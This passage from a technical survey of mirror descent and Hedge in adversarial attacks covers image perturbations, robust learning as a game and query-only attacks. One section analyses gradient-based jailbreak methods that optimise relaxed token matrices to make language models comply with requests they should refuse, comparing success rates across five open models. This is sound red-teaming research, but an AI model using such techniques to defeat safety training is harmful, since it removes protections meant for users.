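where x* is the best fixed choice. For Hedge with uniform starting weights, the divergence is at most log n. Pinsker's inequality, which says that the KL divergence is at least half the squared ℓ1 distance, gives ρ = 1 in the ℓ1 norm. The dual norm is then the ℓ∞ norm, which is at most 1 if no gradient entry exceeds 1 in size. The bound becomes log n/η + ηT/2, and the best choice, η = √(2 log n/T), gives √(2T log n).

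The Euclidean bound is √(nT) because it contains the gradient's ℓ2 norm, which can reach √n, as in the earlier comparison on the ℓ1 ball. With 3,072 experts and 10,000 rounds, the Hedge bound is about 401 and the Euclidean bound about 5,543. Two points of the simplex are at most 2 apart in ℓ1 distance, so the learner cannot move a full unit along many coordinates at once, but the ℓ2 norm adds up the gradient's entries as if the learner could.

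Rebeschini considers a linear model whose weights lie on the simplex. The statistical error from having only N training examples has a bound of order √(log n/N), so about N Hedge steps bring the optimisation error down to the same order. Under the Euclidean bound, this would take about n/log n times as many steps, or 383 times as many for n = 3,072.

The Euclidean bound can also be lower than Hedge's. If each gradient has a single non-zero entry of size 1, its ℓ2 norm is also 1, and the Euclidean bound falls to √T. Hedge's bound also depends on the starting weights. *Online Learning* (2019) starts from uniform weights because they minimise the negative entropy. If the best choice puts all its weight on an expert that starts at 0.01, the divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.6 instead of the log n that uniform weights give. If that expert starts at zero, the bound is infinite.

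### A Hedge step beside a Euclidean step

If the weights are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the ascent gradient is (0, 0, 1), a Hedge step with η = 2 multiplies the third weight by e² ≈ 7.39, which gives (0.90, 0.09, 0.074). These sum to 1.064, and dividing by the sum gives (0.846, 0.085, 0.069). The first two weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays 10:1.

A Euclidean step with η = 0.1 gives (0.90, 0.09, 0.11), which sums to 1.10. Euclidean projection onto the simplex then subtracts the same amount, 0.033, from every entry, giving (0.867, 0.057, 0.077). The third weight is about the same as under Hedge, but the ratio of the first two has risen to about 15:1, although their gradients were equal. With larger steps, the projection sets an entry to zero, as the last row of the table shows.

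| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Hedge, η = 2 | 0.846 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Euclidean, η = 0.1 | 0.867 | 0.057 | 0.077 |
| Hedge, η = 3.24 | 0.723 | 0.072 | 0.205 |
| Euclidean, η = 0.3 | 0.795 | 0 | 0.205 |

The step sizes in the table differ because η scales an additive change to the weights in the Euclidean update and a multiplicative one in Hedge. With η = 0.1, Hedge would raise the third weight only from 0.0100 to 0.0110. Growth is slow while a weight is small and then accelerates. With η = 2 and the same gradient each time, the third weight goes from 0.069 to 0.355 at the second step and 0.803 at the third. Hedge never sets a positive weight to zero, so a weight that has shrunk can always recover, though it may take many steps. The Euclidean update can set a weight to zero in one step and make it positive again in another.

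### The KL ball is a separate constraint

The feasible set of Hedge is the whole simplex. The KL divergence limits how far each step moves from the current weights, but not how far the weights end up from where they started. If the gradient stays at (0, 0, 1), the weights approach (0, 0, 1), whose divergence from the starting weights is 4.6. An attacker with a limited budget has to add a KL ball as a second constraint.

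The best one-step attack then maximises ⟨g, x′⟩ over points of the simplex with KL(x′‖x) ≤ ε. As for other Bregman balls, the budget contributes a multiplier that sets the length s of the dual step, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds a normalising factor:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ exp(s·gᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(s·gⱼ).

This has the form of a Hedge step, but the budget determines the strength s. The divergence is s⟨g, x′⟩ − log Σⱼ xⱼ exp(s·gⱼ), and its derivative with respect to s is s times the variance of g under the weights x′. The divergence therefore rises with s unless all the gradient entries are equal, so bisection can find the value of s that meets the budget. In the example, the Hedge step with η = 2 has a divergence of 0.077, so it gives the exact worst case for a ball of that radius.

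| Budget ε | Strength s | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.30 | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 3.34 | 0.222 |
| 4.61 or more | no finite value | 1 |

In an attack with several steps, a Hedge step may land at a point x* outside the ball. The exact KL projection takes a weighted geometric mean of each starting weight and its new value, xᵢ^θ (x*ᵢ)^(1−θ), and rescales, with θ found by bisection as before. This projection shrinks the stored sum of gradients, so the ordinary and lazy versions are no longer the same.

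In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) combine the Hedge step with a Euclidean budget. They train a classifier for a new domain against the worst mixture of ten estimated label distributions. An exponentiated gradient step raises the weight of the estimates with the highest loss, and a Euclidean projection then returns the weights to an ℓ2 ball around uniform weights. Both the centre of the ball and the new point lie in the simplex, so the projection only has to move the weights along the straight line between them. The projection takes little compute, but it is not the KL projection, so the standard guarantees for mirror descent do not cover the combination. Kim and colleagues found that their method tolerated a wide range of radii, and they suggest that without prior knowledge the radius could be infinite,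 which leaves plain Hedge on the simplex.

### Entropy on the pixel range

Hedge does not apply directly to an image because the pixel values do not sum to 1. An attacker could divide them by their sum, but no attack could then change the total brightness. The simplex also contains invalid images. If the values of a CIFAR-10 image average 0.5, they sum to 1,536, so any weight above 1/1,536 would scale back to a pixel value above the maximum of 1.

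Without the rescaling, the Hedge update becomes the multiplicative step of the generalised KL divergence, which keeps pixels positive but lets them exceed 1. *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (Amid and Warmuth, 2020) places this step in a family with parameter τ, where the inverse Hessian for one pixel is x^τ. Setting τ = 0 gives the Euclidean step, τ = 1 gives the generalised KL step, and τ = 2 gives the step for −log x, so a larger τ makes dark pixels move less. *Group Entropies and Mirror Duality* (2026) develops another family that includes the KL case.

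To respect both ends of the pixel range, the attacker can return to the entropy x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), which needs no clipping to [0,1]. Its mirror map, log(x/(1 − x)), is called the logit, and the update is

xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = xᵢᵗ exp(ηgᵢ) / (1 − xᵢᵗ + xᵢᵗ exp(ηgᵢ)).

This is Hedge with two weights, x for white and 1 − x for black, and a gradient that raises or lowers the weight on white. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image would run 3,072 of these problems in parallel. With ηg = 1, a pixel at 0.5 moves to 0.731 and one at 0.9 moves to 0.961.

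The perturbation set may still require clipping. For an ℓ∞ ball, the exact projection clips each pixel to within ε of its clean value. The attacker can avoid this too by giving each pixel an entropy on its own permitted interval. If the interval runs from a to b, the mirror map is log((x − a)/(b − x)). For a pixel that starts in the middle of an interval of half-width ε, the change after several steps is

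δᵢ = ε tanh(ηGᵢ/2),

where Gᵢ is the sum of its gradients. With ηGᵢ = 1 the pixel uses 46% of its budget, and with ηGᵢ = 4 it uses 96%. As η grows, δᵢ approaches ε times the sign of Gᵢ, the same limit that the squared ℓq norms reach as q grows.

*Mirror Descent View for Neural Network Quantization* (Ajanthan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this limit to compress networks to weights of −1 and +1. It runs mirror descent with the inverse map tanh(βz) and increases β during training, which makes the tanh steeper and pushes the weights towards these values. An attacker could use the same schedule to end near the corners of an ℓ∞ ball.

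### Why black and white pixels never move

A pixel at exactly 0 has a logit of minus infinity, so adding any finite gradient leaves the logit unchanged and the inverse map returns 0. The update formula also gives 0, since its numerator is a multiple of x. A pixel at 1 is stuck for the same reason, as is a zero weight in Hedge. With the entropy on a permitted interval, pixels get stuck at the ends of that interval. This includes a black pixel in an ℓ∞ ball, which is at the lower end of its interval because it can only get brighter.

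The attacker can start from a random point inside the perturbation set, as PGD often does, or move extreme pixels slightly inwards. A shift of 1/510 is half a grey level, too little to notice, but the shifted pixels still respond slowly. To become 8/255 brighter than in the original image, a black pixel shifted to 1/510 needs ηG = 2.80, while a pixel at 0.5 needs 0.126, about 22 times less. This could make entropy attacks on handwritten digits inefficient, because most pixels in those images are black.

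### The tanh substitution

Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also keeps pixels in range without clipping. The attack writes each pixel as x = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over the unrestricted variable w. To find a small change that produces a chosen wrong label, it minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a measure of how far the attack is from succeeding. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) still uses this substitution.

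Carlini and Wagner compared the substitution with two other methods. Clipping the image after every step can disrupt optimisers with momentum, because it changes the input to the next iteration. Clipping inside the objective leaves flat regions where the gradient is zero and the search can get stuck. On handwritten digits with their preferred objective, all three methods always succeeded. The average ℓ2 size of the change was 3.47 with the substitution, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The choice of method mattered more for some weaker objectives. With one based on the model's probabilities instead of its raw scores, the substitution succeeded in 44% of cases and clipping after each step in 74%.

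The substitution resembles mirror descent with the entropy on [0,1]. Since ½(tanh(w) + 1) is the logistic function of 2w, w is half the logit of x, and the two methods use the same coordinates up to a factor of 2. But mirror descent adds the gradient with respect to x directly to the logit. Gradient ascent on w uses the chain rule, which multiplies that gradient by dx/dw = 2x(1 − x), and the same factor appears again when the change in w becomes a change in x. For very short steps, the speeds at which a pixel moves are

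- mirror descent: dx/dt = x(1 − x)·g,
- tanh substitution: dx/dt = 4x²(1 − x)²·g.

Mirror descent and the substitution move a pixel at the same speed at x = 0.5, but at x = 0.01 the substitution is about 25 times slower. The two methods therefore move the image along different paths, not just at different speeds. Suppose two pixels start at 0.5 and 0.1 and always have equal positive gradients. When the first reaches 0.8, the second is at 0.308 under mirror descent and at 0.194 under the substitution.

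Amid and Warmuth prove a general test. Gradient flow on u, with x = q(u), follows the mirror descent path if the Jacobian of q times its transpose equals the inverse Hessian of h. For the entropy on [0,1] they find that x = ½(1 + sin u) passes, since (½ cos u)² = x(1 − x). The tanh fails for this entropy but passes for another base function. Integrating 1/(4x²(1 − x)²) twice gives

h(x) = ¼(2x − 1) log(x/(1 − x)),

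so in continuous time the tanh substitution is itself a form of mirror descent, with a base function that holds pixels near black and white even more firmly.

These equivalences hold only in the limit of short steps. *Non-convex online learning via algorithmic equivalence* (2022) explains that the test matches the two geometries only to second order and the remaining terms vanish in continuous time. *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) shows that the two updates differ at any finite step size for the substitution that corresponds to the generalised KL divergence, where x is proportional to u². Carlini and Wagner also used the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient entry by a running average of its size. This partly cancels the factor 2x(1 − x), so their attack probably follows neither path closely.

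The substitution becomes entropy mirror descent if the code omits the derivative of the tanh when computing the update for w and absorbs the remaining factor of 2 into the step size. Ajanthan and colleagues point out that network compression already had such a rule, the straight-through estimator, which is exactly mirror descent under certain conditions. Engineers regarded it as a trick to stop gradients from vanishing. Neither version can move a pixel at exactly 0 or 1, where w is infinite, and Carlini and Wagner note in a footnote that they use a factor slightly larger than ½ to avoid dividing by zero.

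### Signed changes

Another option is to apply a multiplicative update to the perturbation δ instead of the image. Since δ can be negative, Kivinen and Warmuth's EG± algorithm writes it as δ = u − v, with all entries of u and v positive. For an attack, each step multiplies uᵢ by exp(ηgᵢ) and vᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), then rescales all 2n numbers so that they sum to ε. This is Hedge on 2n weights, with each weight multiplied by ε. The ℓ1 norm of u − v is at most the sum of the entries of u and v, so the perturbation stays in the ℓ1 ball of radius ε. The regret bound becomes ε√(2T log 2n), only slightly larger than it would be with n weights.

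If u and v start out equal and uniform, the perturbation after several steps is

δᵢ = ε sinh(ηGᵢ) / Σⱼ cosh(ηGⱼ).

For the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) and ε = 0.1 from the steepest-ascent example, one step with η = 1 gives (0.008, −0.010, 0.038), which changes all three pixels and uses 56% of the budget. With η = 5, the result is (0.001, −0.002, 0.097), close to the ℓ1 steepest-ascent step (0, 0, 0.1). The step size thus controls how sparse the attack is.

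Without the rescaling, the product uᵢvᵢ never changes, because the two exponentials cancel. If it starts at β²/4, then δᵢ determines both uᵢ and vᵢ, and the algorithm needs only one number per pixel. Ghai and colleagues show that the result is mirror descent with the hyperbolic entropy,

h(δ) = Σ [δᵢ arcsinh(δᵢ/β) − √(δᵢ² + β²)],

whose update is δᵢ ← β sinh(arcsinh(δᵢ/β) + ηgᵢ). *A Continuous-Time Mirror Descent Approach to Sparse Phase Retrieval* (2020) proves the same equivalence in continuous time.

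The second derivative of h for one pixel is 1/√(δ² + β²). When δ is much smaller than β, this is nearly constant, and the update is close to ordinary gradient ascent with step size βη. When δ is much larger, the update is multiplicative. With β = 0.01 and ηg = 0.5, an unchanged pixel moves by 0.005, while a pixel that the attack has already changed by 0.1 moves by another 0.065. The second derivative is finite at δ = 0, so every pixel can start to move, including a black one.

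The parameter β also determines which regret bound applies. For β ≥ 1 on the unit ℓ2 ball, Ghai and colleagues prove a bound of 4G√T, where G bounds the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. On the unit ℓ1 ball with β = 1/n, their bound is 3G√(2T log 3n), where G bounds the largest gradient entry. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with βη held fixed, varying β hardly changed the training loss, but smaller values gave sparser weights. The same tendency might help an attacker who wants to change few pixels, although an attack has far fewer steps than training does for sparsity to develop.

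Both signed methods, EG± and the hyperbolic entropy, limit the perturbation δ but not the perturbed image x + δ, so the attacker still has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels to this range is the exact projection for the hyperbolic entropy. For EG±, clipping keeps the perturbation inside the ℓ1 ball but leaves some of the budget unused.

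## Hedge in attacks on words and on mixtures of perturbations

Hedge applies directly when an attack involves choosing from a finite list. The list may contain ways to corrupt an input, models to fool or words to put in a sentence, and either the attacker or the defender may maintain the weights over the list.

### Robust learning as a zero-sum game

*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) considers an adversary who can corrupt each input in at most m known ways. In the paper's example, a classifier decides which employees deserve a bonus, and a manager can round an employee's reported hours up or down. The perturbation set S(x) is then a short list instead of a ball, and its members need not be close to x in any norm.

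The learner wants few errors and the adversary wants many, so the two play a zero-sum game. Both may need to randomise. Suppose there are two corruptions and two classifiers, and each classifier fails on a different corruption. If the learner commits to one classifier, the adversary can make it fail every time. If the learner picks a classifier at random for each prediction, and the adversary can't see the pick, the error is one half. The adversary can also guarantee an error of one half by putting equal weight on the two corruptions. By the minimax theorem, the two guarantees are always equal when both players may randomise, and the error they guarantee is called the value of the game.

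Feige and colleagues find near-optimal strategies for both players by running Hedge for the adversary. Every corruption of every training example starts with the same weight. Each round has three steps.

1. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 for each example separately.
2. Find the classifier with the lowest error on the corrupted examples under these weights.
3. Multiply by 1 + η the weight of every corruption on which that classifier errs.

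After T rounds, the learner keeps all T classifiers and draws one at random for each prediction. The adversary's strategy is the average of its T sets of weights. The error is 0 or 1, so the third step multiplies each weight by exp(log(1 + η) × error), which is a Hedge step of size log(1 + η).

Suppose η = 0.5 and an example has three corruptions, each with weight 0.33. If the first classifier errs only on the third corruption, the weights become (0.29, 0.29, 0.43), so an error on that corruption counts more against the next classifier. If the next classifier errs only on the first corruption, the weights become (0.375, 0.25, 0.375).

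The guarantee follows from the regret bound. In each round the learner responds as well as possible to the current weights, so its error is at most the value of the game. Low regret means that no fixed choice of corruptions would have done much better for the adversary than the weights it used, so the worst-case error of the learner's mixture is also close to the value.

Feige and colleagues prove that both strategies are within ε of optimal after 4N log m/ε² rounds, where N is the number of training examples. If the error is an average over the examples, the factor N is unnecessary. Each example has its own copy of Hedge, with regret at most 2√(T log m) after T rounds, so the regret per round is at most ε after 4 log m/ε² rounds. For ten corruptions and ε = 0.05, that is about 3,700 rounds for a training set of any size.

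Good performance on the training set must also carry over to new inputs. Feige and colleagues' bound on the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε⁴. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour reduce this to 1/ε² and allow infinitely many candidate classifiers in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (2018). But their bound also grows as m log m, so the older bound can be smaller when the list of corruptions is long. They extend the algorithm to several classes and to regression, where it multiplies weights by 1 + η × loss. For fractional losses, this only approximates a Hedge step.

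The method does not scale to the usual perturbation sets for images. Even if the attacker could only move each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image up or down by ε, the list would have 2³⁰⁷² entries, and no computer could store that many weights. The bound on the number of rounds is still plausible, at 3.4 million for an error of 0.05, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, which is only about 2,100. The second step is also a problem, because nobody knows how to find the best neural network for a given set of weighted examples.

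### Attacks on several models at once

In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) put the weights on the defender's n classifiers. The defender picks one at random, and the attacker wants a perturbation that works whichever is picked. In each round, the attacker computes a perturbation against the current weights, and a multiplicative update then shifts weight towards the classifiers that the perturbation did not fool. The final attack draws at random from the perturbations of all rounds. If the attacker finds the best perturbation in every round, the attack is within δ of optimal after a number of rounds proportional to (log n)/δ².

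They tested the attack on five ImageNet networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 and recorded, for each image, the accuracy of the network that resisted best. Attacking the average of the networks' scores left this accuracy at 55%, a single round with equal weights left it at 36%, and the full algorithm left it at 24.2%. Accuracy averaged over the five networks was similar for the last two methods (16.2% and 15.1%), so the reweighting mostly helped against whichever network was hardest to fool.

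The quality of the perturbations can matter more than the weights. Perdomo and Singer tested linear classifiers of handwritten digits, for which they could compute the best perturbation exactly. The full algorithm reduced accuracy to 16.8%, and a single round reduced it to 30%. When PGD replaced the exact computation, the full algorithm reduced accuracy only to 52%. Perdomo and Singer also prove that finding the best perturbation is NP-hard when the number of linear classifiers can grow with the input dimension.

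Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, also weight the models by how hard they are to fool, but without Hedge. Let Fᵢ(δ) be low when the perturbation δ fools model i. For K models, their attack solves

min over δ of max over w of { Σ wᵢFᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − u‖₂² },

where w lies in the simplex and u gives every model the weight 1/K. The penalty keeps w from jumping to whichever model is currently hardest. To update w, the algorithm takes a gradient step and then a Euclidean projection onto the simplex. The penalty is Euclidean too.

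A KL penalty would give different weights. Suppose four models have F = (2, 1, 0, 0), and γ = 3. The best weights under the Euclidean penalty are (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0), so the attack ignores the last two models until they become harder to fool. A KL penalty of matching strength near equal weights gives (0.71, 0.19, 0.05, 0.05), so every model keeps some weight. Still, the choice can't matter much with so few models, since for K = 4 the worst-case regret bounds from the previous section are 1.67√T for Hedge and 2√T for the Euclidean update.

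Wang and colleagues compare their adaptive weights with fixed equal weights. On four classifiers of digit images, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, the adaptive weights raised the share of images on which one perturbation fooled all four from 48.2% to 90.2%. They cut accuracy on the two models that were hardest to fool from 41% and 35% to 7% and 6%, while accuracy on each of the easier two rose by less than 1.5 points.

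The same method can search for one perturbation that works on a whole group of images. With groups of five CIFAR-10 images and a GoogLeNet classifier, it fooled the network on every image in 33.7% of groups, compared with 19.6% for equal weights. With groups of ten, these rates fell to 2.4% and 0.4%, and the method fooled the network on fewer individual images than equal weights did (45.5% compared with 59.0%). Equal weights are therefore better for an attacker who cares about the average success rate.

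In adversarial training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, accuracy under the stronger of the two attacks rose only slightly, from 72.2% to 73.4% on one digit network and from 84.3% to 84.8% on another. None of these experiments includes a KL update, so they support adaptive weights in general but not one geometry over the other.

### Words as points in a simplex

Text models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text of L tokens from a vocabulary of V corresponds to a matrix with L rows and V columns, with a single 1 in each row marking the chosen token. An attacker can't take a small gradient step from one token to another, because there is nothing between them. The standard relaxation lets each row be any point in the simplex, so the model receives, at each position, a weighted average of the vectors that represent the tokens.

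Let X be the relaxed matrix and G the gradient of the attacker's objective. The Hedge update applies to each row of X separately. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) uses this update as the basis of an attack that makes language models comply with requests they should refuse. The attack's objective is the log-probability of a chosen response.

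In theory, the geometry could matter a great deal here. One of the models in these experiments has a vocabulary of about 65,000. For a single row and a linear objective, the regret bound is then 4.7√T for Hedge and 255√T for the Euclidean update. A language model's objective is not linear in X, so these bounds only suggest where an advantage might come from.

The Euclidean alternative comes from Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. They take an additive step and project each row back onto the simplex, which sets most words to exactly zero. In one run, this narrowed the choice from about 65,000 words per position to about ten. They count this sparsity as an advantage because the attack must end with a single word at each position. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), which covers how models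 choose their next word rather than attacks, argues instead that squared Euclidean distance suits probability distributions poorly, especially near the boundary of the simplex, and that mirror descent corrects this. Both arguments are reasonable, since the attack may later need a word that dropped to zero too early, while small weights on thousands of useless words can distort the average that the model receives.

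An earlier method, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), keeps each row in the simplex by writing it as the softmax of unrestricted scores. It takes gradient steps on the scores and adds random noise to imitate the choice of a single word. Setting the noise aside, Hedge adds ηGᵢⱼ to the score of word j in row i, whereas the chain rule gives

η Xᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Σₖ XᵢₖGᵢₖ).

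The extra factor Xᵢⱼ slows down unlikely words, just as the tanh substitution slows down dark pixels. With equal weights on 65,000 words, every score moves tens of thousands of times more slowly for the same η, although an optimiser that rescales gradients can offset much of this. On the language model Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues report that the softmax method reached a success rate of 40% after one minute, while their own reached 87%. They attribute most of the gain to the choice of relaxation.

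### What rounding costs

The attacker must finally replace each row with a single word, usually the one with the largest weight. The resulting text can score much lower on the attack objective than the relaxed matrix. Suppose a position has two possible words, represented by the numbers −1 and 1, and the objective is −e², where e is their weighted average. Equal weights give e = 0 and the best possible objective, 0, while either word alone gives −1.

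Curvature causes the loss in this example. If the objective were linear in the row, at least one single word would always do as well as the best mixture. In general, if no entry of the gradient exceeds B in size between the relaxed and the rounded matrix, rounding changes the objective by at most

2B Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ Xᵢⱼ).

The bound is small only when almost all the weight in each row is on one word. With ten rows, the bound is 2B if the largest weight in each row is 0.9, and 10B if the largest weight is 0.5.

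Tokenization is another source of error, because once the chosen tokens are written out as text, the model may split that text into different tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which adopts Geisler and colleagues' relaxation, therefore converts the rounded tokens to text and back, so that the attack works with the tokens the model will receive.

Geisler and colleagues try to reduce the rounding error by limiting how spread out each row can be, measured by the sum of its squared entries. In their ablation, this limit improved the final cross-entropy from 0.085 to 0.078, but the standard errors were about 0.01, so the difference could be due to chance. They note that effective texts are much harder to find than effective relaxed matrices. The noise in the softmax method does not solve the problem either, because it makes the random samples nearly one-hot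 without pushing the underlying weights towards a single word.

Biswas and colleagues instead add two terms to the quantity they minimise. One is the KL divergence from the rounded row to the relaxed row, which equals −log of the largest weight and so favours concentrated rows. The other is the negative entropy, which favours spread-out rows, although the paper describes it in one place as smoothing and in another as promoting sparsity. The printed formula gives the two terms equal coefficients, so their sum is the same for a one-hot row as for a uniform one. The largest weights rose markedly when Biswas and colleagues switched both terms on, but they do not report success rates without the terms.

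### KL steps against Euclidean projection

Biswas and colleagues tested their attack on five open language models with 200 requests per model, 50 from each of four public collections. They counted an attack as successful only if two automated judges both found the response harmful. The table gives the success rates in percent for their KL method, for Geisler and colleagues' Euclidean method and for GCG, a search that uses gradients to propose replacements for single tokens. The last row pools the five models.

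| Model | KL steps | Euclidean projection | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Vicuna | 31.5 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| Mistral | 60.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| Falcon | 50.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| MPT | 45.5 | 24.5 | 43.0 |
| All five | 41.6 | 26.7 | 35.8 |

With 200 requests, the difference between two rates has a standard error of roughly 3.5 to 5 points. The two-point lead on Vicuna is well within one standard error, while the leads over the Euclidean method on the other four models are too large to be due to chance. The KL method as a whole was clearly stronger in this experiment, but it is much less clear that the KL divergence is the reason.

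Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, the tested method uses Adam, so it differs from plain Hedge. Adam divides each gradient entry by its recent size, so on the first step every non-zero entry becomes roughly 1 or −1. Two words with gradients 3 and 2 therefore get the same boost, whereas Hedge would raise the first relative to the second by a factor of exp(η). One could build the division into the base function, as the AdaGrad attack on images does, but the matching Bregman projection would then no longer be a simple rescaling.

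The Euclidean and KL methods both used Adam, so Adam alone can't explain the gap. But their step sizes differed, and only the KL method had the two extra terms. Any of these differences could affect the success rate.

The Euclidean method was also a reimplementation, which Biswas and colleagues wrote from the description in Geisler and colleagues' paper because the original code was not public. The settings they list do not include the limit on how spread out the rows can be, though the original ablation suggests that leaving it out would make little difference. Geisler and colleagues did all their tuning on an earlier version of Vicuna, and the reimplementation comes closest to the KL method on Vicuna. Perhaps settings that suited Vicuna were poor for the other four models.

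The comparison with GCG has a separate problem, because Biswas and colleagues gave every method the same number of iterations. In Geisler and colleagues' measurements, GCG completed 0.3 iterations per second and the Euclidean method 28.2, so equal iterations gave GCG far more computing time. This may be why GCG beat the Euclidean method on four of the five models, when Geisler and colleagues had found the two about equally effective and the Euclidean method up to ten times faster. Equal iterations are a fair basis for comparing the KL and Euclidean methods, since both spend nearly all their time computing gradients.

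Another result from Biswas and colleagues suggests that the search could be much improved. When they optimised a single added text for all 50 requests in a collection, it succeeded for 37.5% of requests on Vicuna, compared with 31.5% when they optimised a separate text for each request. A perfect search for each request could have found the shared text or something better, so either the search stops well short of the best text or the log-probability of a chosen response predicts success poorly. On the other four models the shared text did worse, as expected.

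The theory does not settle the matter. Biswas and colleagues prove convergence for the plain update with small steps and a smooth objective, but they note that the proof does not cover the version with Adam or non-smooth models. The stated limit is also a point where the gradient is zero, which is too strong for a simplex. With a linear objective, the gradient can be the same nonzero vector everywhere, yet Hedge still converges to the best word. At most, one can expect convergence to a point where no permitted direction improves the objective, and even that would not guarantee anything about the text after rounding.

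A clean test would use the same objective, optimiser and extra terms for both methods, tune both equally, and change only the step and its matching projection. Later work compares attacks more fairly but does not run this test. *Claudini* (2026) gives more than 30 existing methods the same compute budget, which removes the problem of comparing methods at equal iterations. *TROPT* (2026) ranks 14 methods on the same requests, but the two relaxed methods it names are the softmax attack and one that works on word vectors, so its ranking does not compare KL steps with Euclidean projection.

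## Attacks that can only query the model

An attacker who does not have the model's weights cannot compute a gradient. Many models run behind an online service that accepts an input and returns an answer. If the answer includes a probability for each label, the attacker can calculate the loss for any image, and the attack is called score-based. If the answer contains only the predicted label, the attack is called decision-based. In both cases, queries are the main resource the attack uses. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens of queries per image, while decision-based attacks need thousands. Mirror descent needs a gradient, which the attacker can estimate from the label probabilities.

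### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

The two-point estimator compares the loss at the current image x with the loss a short distance away. The attacker draws a vector u whose n entries are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, picks a small ν > 0, and computes

ĝ = u · [l(x + νu) − l(x)]/ν.

For small ν the fraction is close to the slope ⟨g, u⟩, where g is the true gradient. The attacker can't tell which pixels raised the loss, so the estimator gives every pixel equal credit. A single estimate is therefore poor, but the estimates are right on average. The table shows this for the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 1.2). It omits the four directions that are the listed ones with their signs reversed, since they give the same estimates.

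| Direction u | Slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.1 | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −1.3 | (−1.3, −1.3, 1.3) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1.9 | (1.9, −1.9, 1.9) |
| (1, −1, −1) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Average | | (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) |

Every entry of an estimate has size |⟨g, u⟩|, and ⟨g, u⟩² averages ‖g‖₂². The squared ℓ2 norm of an estimate therefore averages n‖g‖₂², and the squared error averages (n − 1)‖g‖₂². The ℓp norm of u is n^(1/p), so the squared ℓp norm of an estimate averages n^(2/p)‖g‖₂², and for p > 2 the squared error in this norm is at most of the same order. For a CIFAR-10 image, the factor n^(2/p) is 3,072 when p = 2, but only e ≈ 2.7 when p = 2 log n ≈ 16. The estimate itself is no more accurate, but its error is spread over thousands of entries, and many small errors add much less to the ℓ16 norm than to the ℓ2 norm.

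Drawing the random directions from a different distribution doesn't reduce the ℓ2 error. In *Mirror Descent Linearized Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Nonconvex Constrained Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues calculate a factor of n + 2 for Gaussian directions and cite a proof that no distribution has a factor below n. Averaging over m independent directions does help, because it divides the squared ℓ2 error by m. For an MNIST digit (n = 784) and m = 69, the squared error is still 11 times ‖g‖₂², and the estimate has a cosine of about 0.28 with the true gradient. With m = 784, the cosine rises to about 0.71.

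### Which perturbation sets benefit

For convex problems, the earlier convergence bound combines the gradient's size in the dual norm with the distance to the solution. If the attacker uses two-point estimates and a squared ℓq norm as the base function, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the number of queries for a given accuracy is proportional to

(p − 1) · n^(2/p) · R²,

where R is the radius of the perturbation set in the ℓq norm. Raising p shrinks the second factor. It also brings q closer to 1, which makes R larger for any set that contains spread-out perturbations. The table gives n^(2/p) · R² for balls of radius r.

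| Perturbation set | Euclidean (p = 2) | General p ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | n r² | n^(2/p) r² |
| ℓ2 ball | n r² | n r² |
| ℓ∞ ball | n² r² | n² r² |

On the ℓ1 ball, taking p = 16 for a CIFAR-10 image lowers the bound by a factor of about 75, even after multiplying by p − 1. On the other two balls, the savings cancel exactly, and the factor p − 1 makes the non-Euclidean bound worse.

Of all attacks, query-only attacks over the ℓ1 ball are where a non-Euclidean mirror map has its clearest theoretical advantage. With exact gradients, the advantage depends on the model, because a gradient with a single large entry favours the Euclidean bound. A two-point estimate avoids this case because its n entries are always equal in size, whatever the true gradient.

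### The entropy-like base function

Shao and Albayrak (2022), in *Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives*, extend this advantage to non-convex objectives. For a perturbation δ, their base function is

h(δ) = Σ [(|δᵢ| + 1/n) log(n|δᵢ| + 1) − |δᵢ|].

The mirror map is sign(δᵢ) log(n|δᵢ| + 1), and the inverse map is sign(zᵢ)(exp|zᵢ| − 1)/n. The second derivative, 1/(|δᵢ| + 1/n), is close to that of the hyperbolic entropy with β = 1/n, and the update behaves similarly. On a CIFAR-10 image, a pixel that has not yet been perturbed moves by 0.0006 when ηg = 1 and by 0.048 when ηg = 5.

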